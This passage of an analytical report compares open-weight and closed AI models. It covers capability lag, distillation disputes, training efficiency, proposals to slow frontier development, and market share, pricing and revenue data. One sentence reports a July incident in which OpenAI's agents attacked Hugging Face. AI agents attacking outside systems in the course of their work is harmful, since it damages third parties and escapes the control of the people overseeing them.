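Dborin gave this little weight. He repeated the exercise for 18 measures from Artificial Analysis and found that the average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but the lag on most other measures had grown moderately. The lag on the headline index had fallen in large part because of coding, where models in general had improved the most.

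When 3 December came, Raschka found K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. He used the Progress Index rather than the index Dborin had extended, so the result doesn't test the forecast exactly, but a three-month lag is well short of parity. It is also shorter than the flat average of five months, partly because K3.1 Pro was only a month old. The lag had probably been over six months on the day before its release.

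The other evidence on the trend is mixed. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the general lag at about three months, with a gap of around 7 points on its index. For the first five months of 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points. The margin of error on the 8-point gap runs from 7 to 11 points, so the gap may not have grown. By 1 September, after K3's release, Mozilla put the gap on Epoch's index at 5 points.

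AISI found that the cyber lag fell from 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the newer range is based on only those two models. In October, Epoch estimated a lag of 6–7 months for GLM-5.3, a later model from the same company as GLM-5.2. The two organisations use different tests, but Epoch's result gives no sign that the lag kept falling.

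Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest claim of a trend, that catch-up times have nearly halved. They calculate that open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of AI agents. Both numbers depend on the models they chose. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, and open models took six months to pass it.

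The 8.5-month figure also measures the time to an updated version of DeepSeek R1, from May 2025. On Raschka's index, the original R1 matched a closed model from 130 days earlier, the day OpenAI released o1-preview. If that counts as catching up, open models took 4.3 months in the reasoning era and at least 4.8 months in the next one, so they didn't get faster.

In Mozilla's data, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This forecast has the same weakness as Dborin's line, because it assumes that rates measured over a period with few major releases will not change. On the mix of public and private benchmarks described above, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and then grew.

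Most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. This comparison includes closed Chinese models and leaves out open American ones such as Llama, so it is not an estimate of the open-weight lag. But it does show that a lag can vary enough for a few good releases to look like a trend.

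The lag of open-weight models seems to rise and fall with each release rather than decline steadily. On Raschka's index, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. K3.1 Pro then had the smallest lag of the four, at 64 days. Moonshot made both K3 and K3.1 Pro, so the recent improvement may reflect one company's progress more than that of open models in general.

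## Whether closed developers will pull away

Closed developers' lead of a few months is smaller than their resources would suggest. In mid-2026, Lambert wrote on Interconnects that he was surprised the best closed models had not moved further ahead over the previous year, given how much more computing power their makers had for training and research. He still expected them to pull away. Whether they do depends largely on what has kept open models close and whether it will continue to.

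### What keeps open models close

Followers spend less because they can go straight to an approach they know is possible, while the first company to build a new kind of model also pays for the experiments that failed. Lambert thinks this is a big part of why Chinese developers get so much from small budgets. In his view, American companies put a lot of effort into large, uncertain advances, while Chinese companies focus on catching up, which is cheaper.

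DeepSeek R1 is the best-known example. Taboga reports computing costs of $5.6 million for the model underneath R1 and about $294,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed, in which the model attempted problems and a program rewarded correct answers. An estimate for GPT-4 is $79 million, more than 13 times the two combined. But later analyses questioned DeepSeek's figures, which also leave out its earlier research and test runs.

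R1 also came out 22 months after GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to match a given model halves every eight months. At that rate, the cost of matching GPT-4 would have fallen nearly sevenfold by then for any competent developer. About half of the remaining gap between sevenfold and 13-fold could disappear if DeepSeek's true costs were only moderately higher. R1 reasoned better than GPT-4, so DeepSeek still did well, but much of its apparent advantage came from training later.

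Kimi K3 achieves such savings by using only 16 at a time of the 896 smaller networks, called experts, that make up part of its network. This avoids most of the computation a model of its size would otherwise need. Moonshot trained it 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. That is close to the factor of about 2.8 that Epoch's trend would predict. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they suggest Moonshot was keeping up with the field rather than outpacing it.

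Many of these methods are public. The academic work behind K3's attention mechanism was available to everyone. *America First*, an essay written soon after Moonshot published K3's weights, notes that American developers have also adopted techniques from Chinese ones. Closed developers can stop publishing their methods, but they cannot sell a model without revealing what it can do. OpenAI kept the training method behind its first reasoning model secret, but DeepSeek matched the model's preview version in about four months.

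### The dispute over distillation

Followers can also distil a closed model by sending it many prompts and training on the replies. In a statement on open-weight models, Anthropic says this lets Chinese companies build better models than their chip supply would ordinarily allow.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of doing this. Anthropic said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to the news site Tokenfeed. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice.

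If each reply were 2,000 tokens long, the three companies would have collected 32 billion tokens, which would cost $800,000 at Claude Opus 4.8's output price of $25 per million. The first stage of training a large model uses trillions of tokens, so 32 billion would add little there. They could matter much more in the second stage, which uses fewer examples. But Anthropic's count of the exchanges does not show how many of them the companies trained on or how much their models improved.

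After Moonshot launched K3, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, claimed that the company had distilled American models to build it. *America First* cites Kratsios and Anthropic, and concludes that K3 is "definitely borrowing something". It also admits that its evidence of Chinese dependence on American models is mostly "a few interesting tweets".

Lambert thinks distillation from American models explains at most a small part of K3's quality. He met members of the Kimi team in China and believes they are solving many of the same problems as engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Ball has similar doubts, which carry some weight because he works for OpenAI, which has condemned distillation and would have reason to play up its effects.

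These claims are compatible, since Moonshot could have copied a great many of Claude's answers and still owe most of K3's quality to its own work. A proper test of how much copying helped would require training a second K3 without any copied answers, which only Moonshot could do. Similarities in style are weak evidence of copying, because Claude's writing is all over the web, where any developer may have collected it.

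The more important disagreement is about what would happen if distillation stopped. In an essay about AI competition in 2028, Anthropic says America and its allies might be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if distillation ends and governments also stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls on chips. This estimate does not show how much ending distillation alone would matter. Lambert does not expect new rules on distillation to decide the balance between open and closed models.

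### Why long tasks are harder to copy

Copying answers works best when the answer is all that matters. An AI agent that repairs a large program may take hundreds of steps, and each step depends on the ones before. Suppose that a student model has learned from a stronger teacher, and that at each step it has a chance e of doing something the teacher would not have done. If the steps are independent, the probability of at least one departure in T steps is

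1 − (1 − e)^T

| Chance of departure at each step (e) | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A student that matches its teacher on 99% of steps will therefore probably deviate at least once in a 100-step task. After that, it may be in a situation that its training examples did not cover. For instance, if the teacher never edited the wrong file, its records contain no example of how to recover from doing so. The student is then more likely to make another mistake, so the formula may understate the problem.

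But a departure doesn't always lead to failure. Two good programmers can fix the same fault in different ways, and an agent can often catch a mistake by running a test and then undo it. If nine departures in ten are harmless or repairable, a student with a 1% chance of departure at each step has only a 0.1% chance of a harmful one. Over 100 steps, its chance of a harmful departure is then about 10%, compared with 63% for a departure of any kind.

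Developers can train a student model to recover from its mistakes. They can let the student attempt a task, then use the teacher to generate the next step from wherever the student has ended up. They can also use reinforcement learning, with or without a teacher, in which the student practises until it finds actions that work. But reinforcement learning requires realistic practice environments, such as a copy of a company's software with tests that check whether a repair succeeded.

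In March, Lambert argued on Interconnects that these environments, and the prompts that set agents to work in them, had become the most important part of training. Closed developers can hide them much more easily than a model's answers, which was one reason he expected the gap to grow. By July, though, he listed environments among the things Moonshot had successfully scaled up for K3. Secrecy may force followers to spend more on building their own environments, but it evidently doesn't stop them.

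K3 was much further behind on long hacking exercises than on general tests. This could be because long tasks are hard to copy, or because Moonshot put less effort into hacking.

### Efficiency helps the leaders too

Cheaper training lets followers reach old levels of capability, but does not necessarily help them catch up. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Greater efficiency has an access effect (more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance) and a performance effect (every developer can get a better model for the same money). The richest developers can use the performance effect to reach new capabilities first, even as older capabilities spread.

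Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on training and a follower spends $100 million. If training becomes twice as efficient, the follower can build a model that would previously have cost $200 million, and the leader can build one that would have cost $2 billion. The leader still has ten times the follower's effective computing power.

If efficiency doubles every eight months, this follower needs about 27 months to reach the leader's current level. Open-weight models catch up much faster. To catch up in four months through efficiency gains alone, a follower would have to spend about 70% of what the leader spent on the model it was matching. Yet Lambert says Chinese developers have raised orders of magnitude less money than American ones.

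Training budgets may differ less than total funding does, because American developers also spend heavily on research and on serving customers. If they don't, something besides the general trend in efficiency must be keeping open models close. The obvious candidates are distillation, better engineering and the savings from following a proven approach.

The argument also assumes that a larger budget keeps buying a noticeably better model. If progress leveled off, followers could catch up even as the leader spent more. Leaders could also pull away without outspending anyone if they found ways to make training more efficient and kept them secret.

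The argument is also about rich developers, and some of them release open weights. Amazon is far richer than Moonshot and publishes the weights of Ergo. If a company like Amazon spent enough to lead the field and still published the weights of its best model, the newest capabilities would be open from the start.

### Reasons to expect a wider lead

Closed developers' lead could grow if AI speeds up research most at the companies that already have the best AI. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, which had access to internal data, thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), dates the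 change to roughly the summer of 2026 and says it is happening across the industry.

METR's estimate is good evidence because METR is independent and saw Anthropic's data, but outsiders cannot check it fully. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. The estimate is also limited to well-specified tasks, and progress on work with vaguer goals may be slower.

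If closed models start improving faster, the effect on open models depends on how open models keep up. Suppose open models are four months behind and keep improving at the old speed, while closed models improve twice as fast. After a year, closed models have made progress that would have taken 24 months at the old speed, and open models are 16 of those months behind. The lag in calendar time has grown to eight months, meaning that open models are as good as closed models were eight months earlier.

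Suppose instead that open developers reproduce each advance four months after it appears, however large it is. The lag stays at four months, but closed models make twice as much progress in that time. Customers would then see a bigger difference between the best open and closed models, and might pay more for the closed one.

So far, faster research at Anthropic has not lengthened the public lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, was only about two months behind on Raschka's index. Open developers can also speed up their research with AI, including the coding tools that closed developers sell. The results of Anthropic's faster research may also be in models it has not released. Lambert (2026) discussed self-improving AI and the Chinese lag with a researcher from Epoch AI in September, in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, and reported that both were very uncertain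 about where things were heading.

#### Computing power

Closed developers' advantage in computing power may also become more useful once AI can do research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A company cannot easily hire nine times as many good human researchers, but with capable AI it could use extra chips to run more AI researchers and experiments at the same time.

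The difference already looks large from inside Moonshot. Lambert says its researchers were shocked when he joked that an average researcher at OpenAI might have the equivalent of a few thousand H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip. Chinese developers have had fewer customers to serve, so they could use a larger share of their chips for training. K3's popularity threatens that advantage, although publishing the weights lets other companies serve some of the demand.

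Parrack's ratio compares countries, not open and closed developers, so it is a reason to expect Anthropic to pull away from Moonshot but not from Amazon, which can publish the weights of models trained on American chips.

#### Models kept inside the company

Closed developers may be further ahead than their products suggest. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

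A developer can use an internal model to help train the smaller models it sells, without letting rivals distil the internal model. If the best models stayed internal, closed developers could move further ahead in capability while open models caught up with the products on sale. The first condition for coexistence would then hold only if unreleased models counted, and closed developers would still have trouble charging high prices for the models they released.

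#### Data from use

Lambert thinks the first clear technical area in which closed developers can dominate is training on feedback from people who use Claude Code and Codex at work. He also expects large gaps to appear in fields such as law and healthcare. Developers could learn a lot about programming from public code, but much of what they need in those fields is not on the public web.

He adds on Interconnects that the best closed developers can design their models, tools and serving systems to work together, while an open model has to run on many different systems. He thinks this will always let those closed developers provide a given level of intelligence most efficiently.

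Thompson has become less sure that this kind of integration matters. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) writes that he found it very difficult but possible to build his own harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told him that Microsoft uses one harness for its own models, OpenAI's, Anthropic's and any open-weight model a customer wants to add. Customers of such a product could change models without learning new software. Microsoft would also be well placed to collect the record of what they did, which would leave the model's developer with less private data to train on.

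### If closed developers slow down

In March, Lambert saw only a small chance that open models would win outright. They would need a scientific breakthrough that the leading developers did not learn about, or progress would have to stall. After K3, he wrote that most people should raise their estimate of China's chance of taking the lead through more efficient training. The leading developers could also choose to slow progress at the frontier.

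Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports on a July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. In September, Amodei argued that developers should slow down now. He was worried about AI improving itself and about the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

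Amodei proposes that each company admit independent evaluators with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. He believes a coordinated slowdown is possible without developers losing their commercial advantage or America losing its lead. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American developers and policymakers fear losing the lead to China if the United States slows down alone.

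Whether open models would catch up depends on how much they rely on closed ones. Suppose open models are four months behind when closed developers halve their speed. Let d be the share of open developers' progress that depends on the closed frontier, through distillation or by following proven ideas. That share of progress also halves, and the rest continues as before. Open models then catch up after 8 / (1 − d) months.

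| Share of progress that depends on closed models (d) | Months until open models catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 80 |
| 1 | Never |

Amodei writes that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risks. If closed developers worked at half speed, they would need two years to gain one extra year. Open models would catch up within those two years unless more than two-thirds of their progress depended on closed models.

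*America First* considers the possibility that d is high. It suggests that if Chinese developers mainly follow American models, the United States could slow AI everywhere without a treaty. It also notes that some people blame distillation for China's progress yet fear that China would overtake a slower America, and that these views seem to be in tension. They are, but both can be true, because a company can reach the frontier by copying and then continue more slowly by itself. The essay calls its argument speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from public American models, which would estimate d directly.

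Slowing to half speed could help or hurt a closed developer financially. If open models depended entirely on closed ones, they would stay the same distance behind but take eight months to cover it instead of four, so the developer would have twice as long to earn back the cost of each model. If open models did not depend on closed ones at all, they would catch up in eight months.

Parrack thinks the United States can slow down without losing its main advantage over China, which is computing power, not a few months of research. Parrack considers several ways this could go wrong, including China pooling its chips when American companies cannot, and export controls failing. The argument is less reassuring for a company that sells models. If an open model matches what Anthropic sells, customers can leave even if Anthropic has nine times as many chips.

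Thompson accepts that the concern about safety is sincere, but thinks slowing down could also benefit the leading developers commercially. He argues that it would help them deal with what he calls overhangs, which have built up because models are improving so quickly. One is a capability overhang, which usually means that models can do more than people have learned to use them for. With more time, Anthropic and OpenAI could build better products around their models' existing abilities, and might keep customers even as open models caught up. Microsoft and the companies that host open models would have the same extra time to improve their own products.

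By November, Amodei was proposing legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, and suggests speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also wants the United States to keep its chip export controls while it seeks cooperation with China. American speed limits would apply to Anthropic and OpenAI but not to Moonshot. Export controls could slow Moonshot by limiting its chips, but they would not affect an American company that publishes its weights, such as Amazon. A law meant to preserve the current order would therefore have to cover Amazon as well.

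## Whether open models take away the income that pays for frontier training

Between January 2025 and July 2026, the four leading American developers' share of tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter fell from 64% to 23%, but they sold far more tokens there. Taboga estimates that weekly traffic to the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI grew from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens, while total weekly traffic grew from 0.53 trillion to 58 trillion.

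Nearly all of the fall came in the last six months, since their share was still 62% in January 2026. Between then and July, their volume nearly tripled, while everyone else's grew more than 15-fold. The other 77% includes closed models from smaller companies as well as open-weight models. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, a blog post by the investor Tomasz Tunguz, puts open-weight models at 69.1% of the tokens that could be classified as open or closed.

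Closed developers might have sold more if open models had not existed, so their growth doesn't prove that they lost no sales to them. Token counts are also a poor measure of income, because a token from a leading closed model costs several times as much as one from a typical open model.

### Shares of use and shares of money

Two studies measured both usage and spending on OpenRouter. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated spending between May and September 2025 from list prices. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used licensed records of what customers paid.

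| Period | Source | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week of 2024 | Borri and colleagues | 84.4% | 48.1% |
| May to September 2025 | Nagle and Yue | 20.7% | 4.2% |
| Mid-April 2026 | Borri and colleagues | 48.4% | 15.3% |

In April 2026, open models accounted for nearly half of usage but less than a sixth of spending. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, explains this with a rule of thumb that customers use closed models for high-value tasks and open ones for large amounts of lower-value work. The first row shows that open models were once even more popular on OpenRouter, but it was then a small site for enthusiasts, so the early figures are weak evidence about the wider market.

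Nagle and Yue's work gives a rough idea of how much income open models took from closed developers in 2025. They calculated that total spending would rise by only 1.0–3.5% if open models disappeared and each user moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Closed developers would also receive the 4% of spending that had gone to open models, so they would gain about 5–8% of the market in total.

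By April 2026 the possible loss was larger. Closed developers would have earned 18% more on OpenRouter if users of open models had spent the same money on closed ones, and 94% more if those users had bought the same number of tokens at the average closed price. The 94% figure is much too high, because many people would not pay five times as much for the same routine work. Neither estimate includes the income closed developers lose when they cut prices to compete.

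#### How typical is OpenRouter?

Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's tokens. Its customers are mostly developers, and 70% of accounts use at least two providers. Someone who wants only Claude can buy it from Anthropic, and a bank worried about security will probably sign a contract with the model's developer. OpenRouter's data also exclude subscriptions to products such as ChatGPT.

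OpenRouter's data misses a lot of open-model use as well, because some companies run models on their own machines and others go straight to a host. Cloutier and colleagues report that one host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, nearly five times OpenRouter's daily traffic in July. Nagle and Yue think the OpenRouter data, on balance, overstates the popularity of open models.

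But open models have also gained share outside OpenRouter. Gillin (2026) reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that their share of tokens on a similar service, run by the software company Vercel, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Gillin found that businesses were matching models to tasks and still using frontier ones.

An employee of an open-weight developer has claimed that three providers hold about 88% of American companies' use of models through APIs. The figure probably comes from the Menlo Ventures estimate mentioned earlier, in which the shares of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google add up to 88%, but that estimate measures revenue rather than use. Closed models received 85% of spending on OpenRouter in April, so most of the apparent conflict between the 88% and OpenRouter's 23% comes from comparing money with tokens.

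### The price of a token and the cost of a task

People who cite Nagle and Yue disagree about how much more closed models cost, partly because the paper gives more than one figure. Its main result is that open models cost 15.66% as much as closed ones, which makes closed models about 6.4 times as expensive. Elsewhere it gives average prices per million tokens of $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, a ratio of about eight. MIT Sloan's summary uses the second comparison, saying that open models cost 87% less. Taboga says "around six times" but cites the $1.86 and $0.23 prices in brackets.

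The shares in the table above can be used to check the two price comparisons. If open models had 20.7% of the tokens and 4.2% of the spending, the average closed token cost about six times as much as the average open one. This is a better estimate of the difference in customers' bills, because the spending figures include the tokens a model writes, while the price comparisons count only the tokens a customer sends. The same calculation for April 2026 gives about five.

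Token price is a poor guide to the cost of a job, as K3 showed. Taboga's full comparison gives the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with six models available in July 2026.

| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Cost of running the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $25 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30 | $3,443 |
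| Kimi K3 | Open | $15 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $6 | $640 |

K3 generated about 130 million tokens during the tests, compared with a median of about 63 million for other models. Claude Fable 5 costs 3.3 times as much as K3 per output token but only 2.3 times as much for the same set of tests. The cheapest model in the table, xAI's Grok 4.5, is closed, although it scored somewhat lower than K3. Customers who wanted to save money could therefore also choose a closed model, and Anthropic would have faced some pressure on its prices even without open weights.

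For some work, a more expensive model brings no benefit. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compared models on a cybersecurity benchmark. Under the benchmark's usual limit, the open-weight model K3 scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, and a run with K3 cost $27. With a higher limit, GLM-5.3-flash, another open-weight model, scored highest at $2 a run. Among the leading models, spending more did not measurably improve scores. This is only one benchmark, but a company with a similar task would have little reason to pay for a frontier model.

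### Why prices are falling

Falling prices do not necessarily reduce margins, because the cost of inference is falling too. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and calculated the cost of reaching a given score on several benchmarks. That cost fell by a factor of five to ten each year.

To find out why prices were falling, the study looked at open-weight models separately. Competition between hosts should keep these models' prices close to running costs, so price changes should mostly reflect better technology. After allowing for cheaper chips, the study attributed a threefold annual fall in prices to more efficient models and software. Closed models' prices fell somewhat faster, which suggests that competition was also reducing margins, but this effect was smaller than the technical one.

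The price companies actually paid per million tokens kept falling in 2026, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 by early October, a drop of 41%, according to *硅谷最牛兄妹档还在讲着最昂贵的故事，但中国大模型已把价格打到冰点* (陈, 2026), a Tencent News article about Anthropic's finances.

Technical progress alone would have lowered the price by roughly this much. A threefold annual fall would bring $1.15 down to about $0.66 in six months. If the cost of inference fell at that rate, developers kept about the same percentage margin on each sale and made up for the lower price with volume. The match may be partly coincidence, since the average price also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, and Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of achieving a benchmark score, not the cost of a token. Still, a 41% drop in price does not prove that margins collapsed.

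Closed developers also competed hard with each other in the same months. OpenAI returned to the business market in September with GPT-6 at half its previous price, and Anthropic priced Claude Opus 5.5 20% below its predecessor. The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity* reports that at Rippling, which makes personnel software, Anthropic's models did 57% of engineers' coding work in May and OpenAI's did 16%, but OpenAI has since overtaken Anthropic. Parekh's (2026) *AI: Anthropic’s Margin, OpenAI’s Opportunity* adds that OpenAI offered discounts to the coding company Replit, the training company DataCamp and an American bank.

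K3 also went on sale through Amazon's cloud on 18 September, alongside Claude. 陈 notes that companies had often chosen Claude because they could buy it through an existing cloud account, and they could now buy K3 the same way. OpenAI's price cut and K3's arrival at Amazon came within weeks of each other, so it is impossible to tell from the fall in prices how much pressure came from each. Customers have moved work from Claude to both closed and open-weight rivals, as Rippling did with OpenAI and the start-up Lindy did with DeepSeek.

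### How investors reacted to open releases

Share prices are another kind of evidence, because investors lose money if they misjudge who will profit from AI. Taboga compares how markets moved after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and after Moonshot announced K3.

| | After R1 (24–27 January 2025) | After K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
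| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu AI | No figure | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | No figure | −17.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | No figure | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | No figure | −1.8% |

The overall market fell by almost the same amount each time, but different companies lost the most. Taboga's explanation is that R1 made investors doubt how many chips AI would need, because DeepSeek reported very low training costs. K3 came with no such claim and cost nearly as much to use as the leading closed models. Its release mainly showed investors that one more company could supply a model of that quality.

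The companies whose shares fell most after K3 were its closest competitors, Zhipu AI (which makes the GLM models under the name Z.ai) and MiniMax. Both publish weights. Alibaba's shares hardly moved. It also publishes strong open models, but it has a cloud business and many other sources of income. On this evidence, investors thought K3 threatened other small developers of open models more than it threatened Anthropic.

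Taboga warns that none of these numbers measures the effect of a model. Both periods fell in an earnings season, when companies report their results. In July 2026, investors were also revaluing chip companies, and the conflict between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Taboga did not try to separate these causes, and chose the dates partly from press accounts of when the market reacted. The effect of K3 could be larger or smaller than the figures in the table.

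The futures for OpenAI and Anthropic are even weaker evidence, because they traded on cryptocurrency exchanges before either company had listed its shares, and there may have been few buyers and sellers. Investors can also be wrong. Their fear that R1 would reduce demand for chips proved mistaken, at least in the year to April 2026, when Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion.

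#### Evidence from many releases

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examines 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. Studying many releases reduces the risk of mistaking one week's news for the effect of a model. The study looks at the yield on US government bonds, the annual return an investor gets from holding them. Long-term yields reflect investors' expectations of growth, inflation and the demand for borrowing over many years.

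Björkegren compared yields 15 trading days before each release with yields up to 15 trading days after it. Many of these periods overlapped, so the study used a regression to estimate the effects of open and closed releases together. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13–0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11–0.15 points around open ones. When Björkegren combined the two kinds, the effects roughly cancelled out.

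The difference between open and closed releases held up in most checks, which included using shorter and longer periods, leaving out individual releases, and comparing the results with randomly chosen dates. The rise around open releases was less certain because some tests could not clearly separate it from the general trend. Neither a model's quality nor whether it came from China explained the pattern.

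Yields rose after open releases. If Ball were right that open models deter investment in AI, yields should have fallen, other things being equal, because companies would want to borrow less. One possible explanation Björkegren gives is that open models let many more companies invest in AI, for example by building their own computing clusters, which would increase the demand for credit.

But this is only weak evidence against Ball. Thousands of ordinary companies could borrow more to use open models while a few frontier developers found it harder to raise money. Yields might also rise because investors expect more inflation, and Björkegren found some sign of this. The study's estimates for shares in American AI companies are more relevant. They suggest lower returns around open releases, particularly in 2023 and 2024, but are too imprecise to be conclusive. The sample also ends before K3,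 and open models had a much smaller share of business then.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and spend

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and these provide direct evidence of how closely a closed developer's income matches its costs. The table combines 陈's figures for 2025 and for revenue in the second quarter of 2026 with the later results in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

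| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Revenue as a share of operating costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | −$8.1 billion | 36% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.5 billion | +$1.0 billion | 109% |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | 97% |

In 2025 Anthropic's customers paid for little more than a third of its operating costs, which include research and training new models as well as inference. Investors paid for the rest. By the middle of 2026 customers were covering nearly all of these costs, even though the use of open models had grown greatly over the same period.

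Anthropic returned to a loss in the third quarter mainly because it spent $5 billion on expensive short-term computing capacity, which suggests a shortage of chips more than a shortage of customers. It also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The net loss is therefore weak evidence about whether selling AI is profitable.

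Future costs are a greater concern. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, and expects to pay another $150–175 billion for computing. Spread evenly over ten years, the $895.4 billion would come to about $90 billion a year. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, puts Anthropic's revenue in late November at an annual rate of $81 billion. The actual payment schedule may be quite different, but Anthropic needs to keep growing.

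OpenAI is in a similar position. Parekh puts its annualized revenue at about $70 billion and its computing commitments at $750 billion. The company is still private, so outsiders know less about its losses.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters. At that pace it would grow 4.7-fold in a year. Bengio and colleagues report that development costs have been growing 3.5-fold a year, so revenue would grow more slowly than costs have if its quarterly growth fell below about 37%. Nolan reports that revenue growth had already slowed from about 144% in the previous quarter.

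Labs could also lose much of this income quickly. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of it comes from customers who pay for the tokens they use, and a smaller part from subscriptions. According to 陈, Anthropic acknowledges that many large customers have no long-term contract. The top 1% of business customers account for about 80% of business revenue at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so revenue could fall substantially if a few of them switched.

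### Margins before and after an open model catches up

Anthropic's accounts combine income from new models with income from older ones that open models have matched, so they don't directly show how much a model earns after its lead ends. In the cost-recovery model described earlier, the developer needed no lead if its margin after open models caught up was a quarter of its early margin.

Nagle and Yue's data suggest that closed models kept earning a lot in 2025 after open ones had caught up. They calculated how much customers would save by switching from each closed model to an open one that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less, wherever one existed. The savings came to 57–80% of all spending on OpenRouter, depending on the benchmark and how they chose the replacement.

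Customers can't save more than they spend, so at least 57% of spending went to closed models that a cheaper open model had already outscored on the benchmark. GPT-4.1, for instance, got far more use than the open model Qwen 235B, which scored higher on two benchmarks and cost about a tenth as much. So a closed model doesn't lose all its income as soon as an open equivalent appears.

Some of these closed models were probably better than their scores suggested, because Nagle and Yue used public benchmarks, and open models tend to do better on those than on private ones. If so, open models had not fully caught up, and some of the money still paid for better performance. The rest reflects trust, the difficulty of switching and other complementary assets, whose effects the study could not separate.

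Borri and colleagues found signs that switching between models within an application was still uncommon in 2026. Only 35.8% of the applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month, so few can have been sending each request to the cheapest adequate one. But customers didn't stay with a model for long. Among accounts that tried a closed model, only 5.4% were still using it in the twelfth week, compared with 4.8% for open models. A developer may keep some income from a model after an open one matches it, but many customers will soon be using a newer model.

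The later margin has probably shrunk since 2025. Open models' share of spending on OpenRouter rose from 4% to 15% by April 2026, and their share of tokens kept growing afterward. Tunguz puts that token share at 69.1%. If closed tokens still cost about five times as much as open ones, closed models' share of spending would be about 70%, down from 85% in April.

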